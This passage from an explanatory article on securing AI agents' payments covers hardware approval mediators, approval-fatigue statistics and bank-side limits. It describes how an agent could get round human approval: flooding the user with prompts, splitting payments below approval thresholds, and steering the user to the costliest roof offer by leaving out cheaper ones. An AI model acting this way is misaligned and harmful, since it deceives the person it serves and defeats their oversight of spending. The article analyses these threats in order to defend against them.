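A mediator on the display and keyboard cables, such as ProtectIOn's IOHub, would be separate from the host and could show a whole contract on Anna's large monitor. It could also tell her approval from the agent's, because the agent's clicks and keystrokes arise inside the host and never pass through the socket where her keyboard is plugged in. The bank would still need proof that the key belongs to a genuine device. None of the three papers builds or tests such a mediator.

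### People who approve without reading

The best published figures on how people answer agents' questions concern programming rather than payments. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before it runs commands, and users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently consider some questions more carefully than others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

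In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a programming session. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An AI model used as an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify replacing most of the prompts with the automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. People may well look more carefully at a rare question about their own money. Still, many testers took part and the failure was severe, so a designer shouldn't count on users to read every prompt when they see dozens a day.

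An agent can also produce those prompts deliberately. Suppose Anna correctly refuses a false payment nine times out of ten, and the gateway blocks the agent after three refusals. The chance that she approves one of the three is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

With 20 attempts, it would be 88 percent. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, limits reduced the success rate of flooding the user with requests from 100 percent to between 45 and 60 percent.

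Asking the user less often can help, but only if dangerous actions still require approval. An agent could split a large payment into amounts too small to need approval. This worked every time in the simulations until the gateway also limited the total, by default to 200 dollars in ten minutes.

### When everything on the card is true

A user who reads carefully can still approve a bad payment. Suppose Anna's agent collects offers for a roof repair and recommends the most expensive one. It describes that company's good reviews correctly but leaves out two cheaper offers. The card shows the company's correct name, account and price. Anna approves exactly what she sees, and the bank receives a valid signature.

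No trusted screen can detect this deception, because it happened before the payment existed. AI systems have outperformed expert human persuaders in experiments, and an agent that reads its user's email has a good deal of information about what will convince that user. Anna can protect herself by looking for other offers without the agent, but this takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

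A spending limit or a waiting period for new recipients reduces the damage without depending on Anna's judgement when she approves a payment. The bank has to enforce either one, and Anna must not be able to lift it with just one more tap on the same card, because an agent that can persuade her to make the payment can also persuade her to lift the restriction first.
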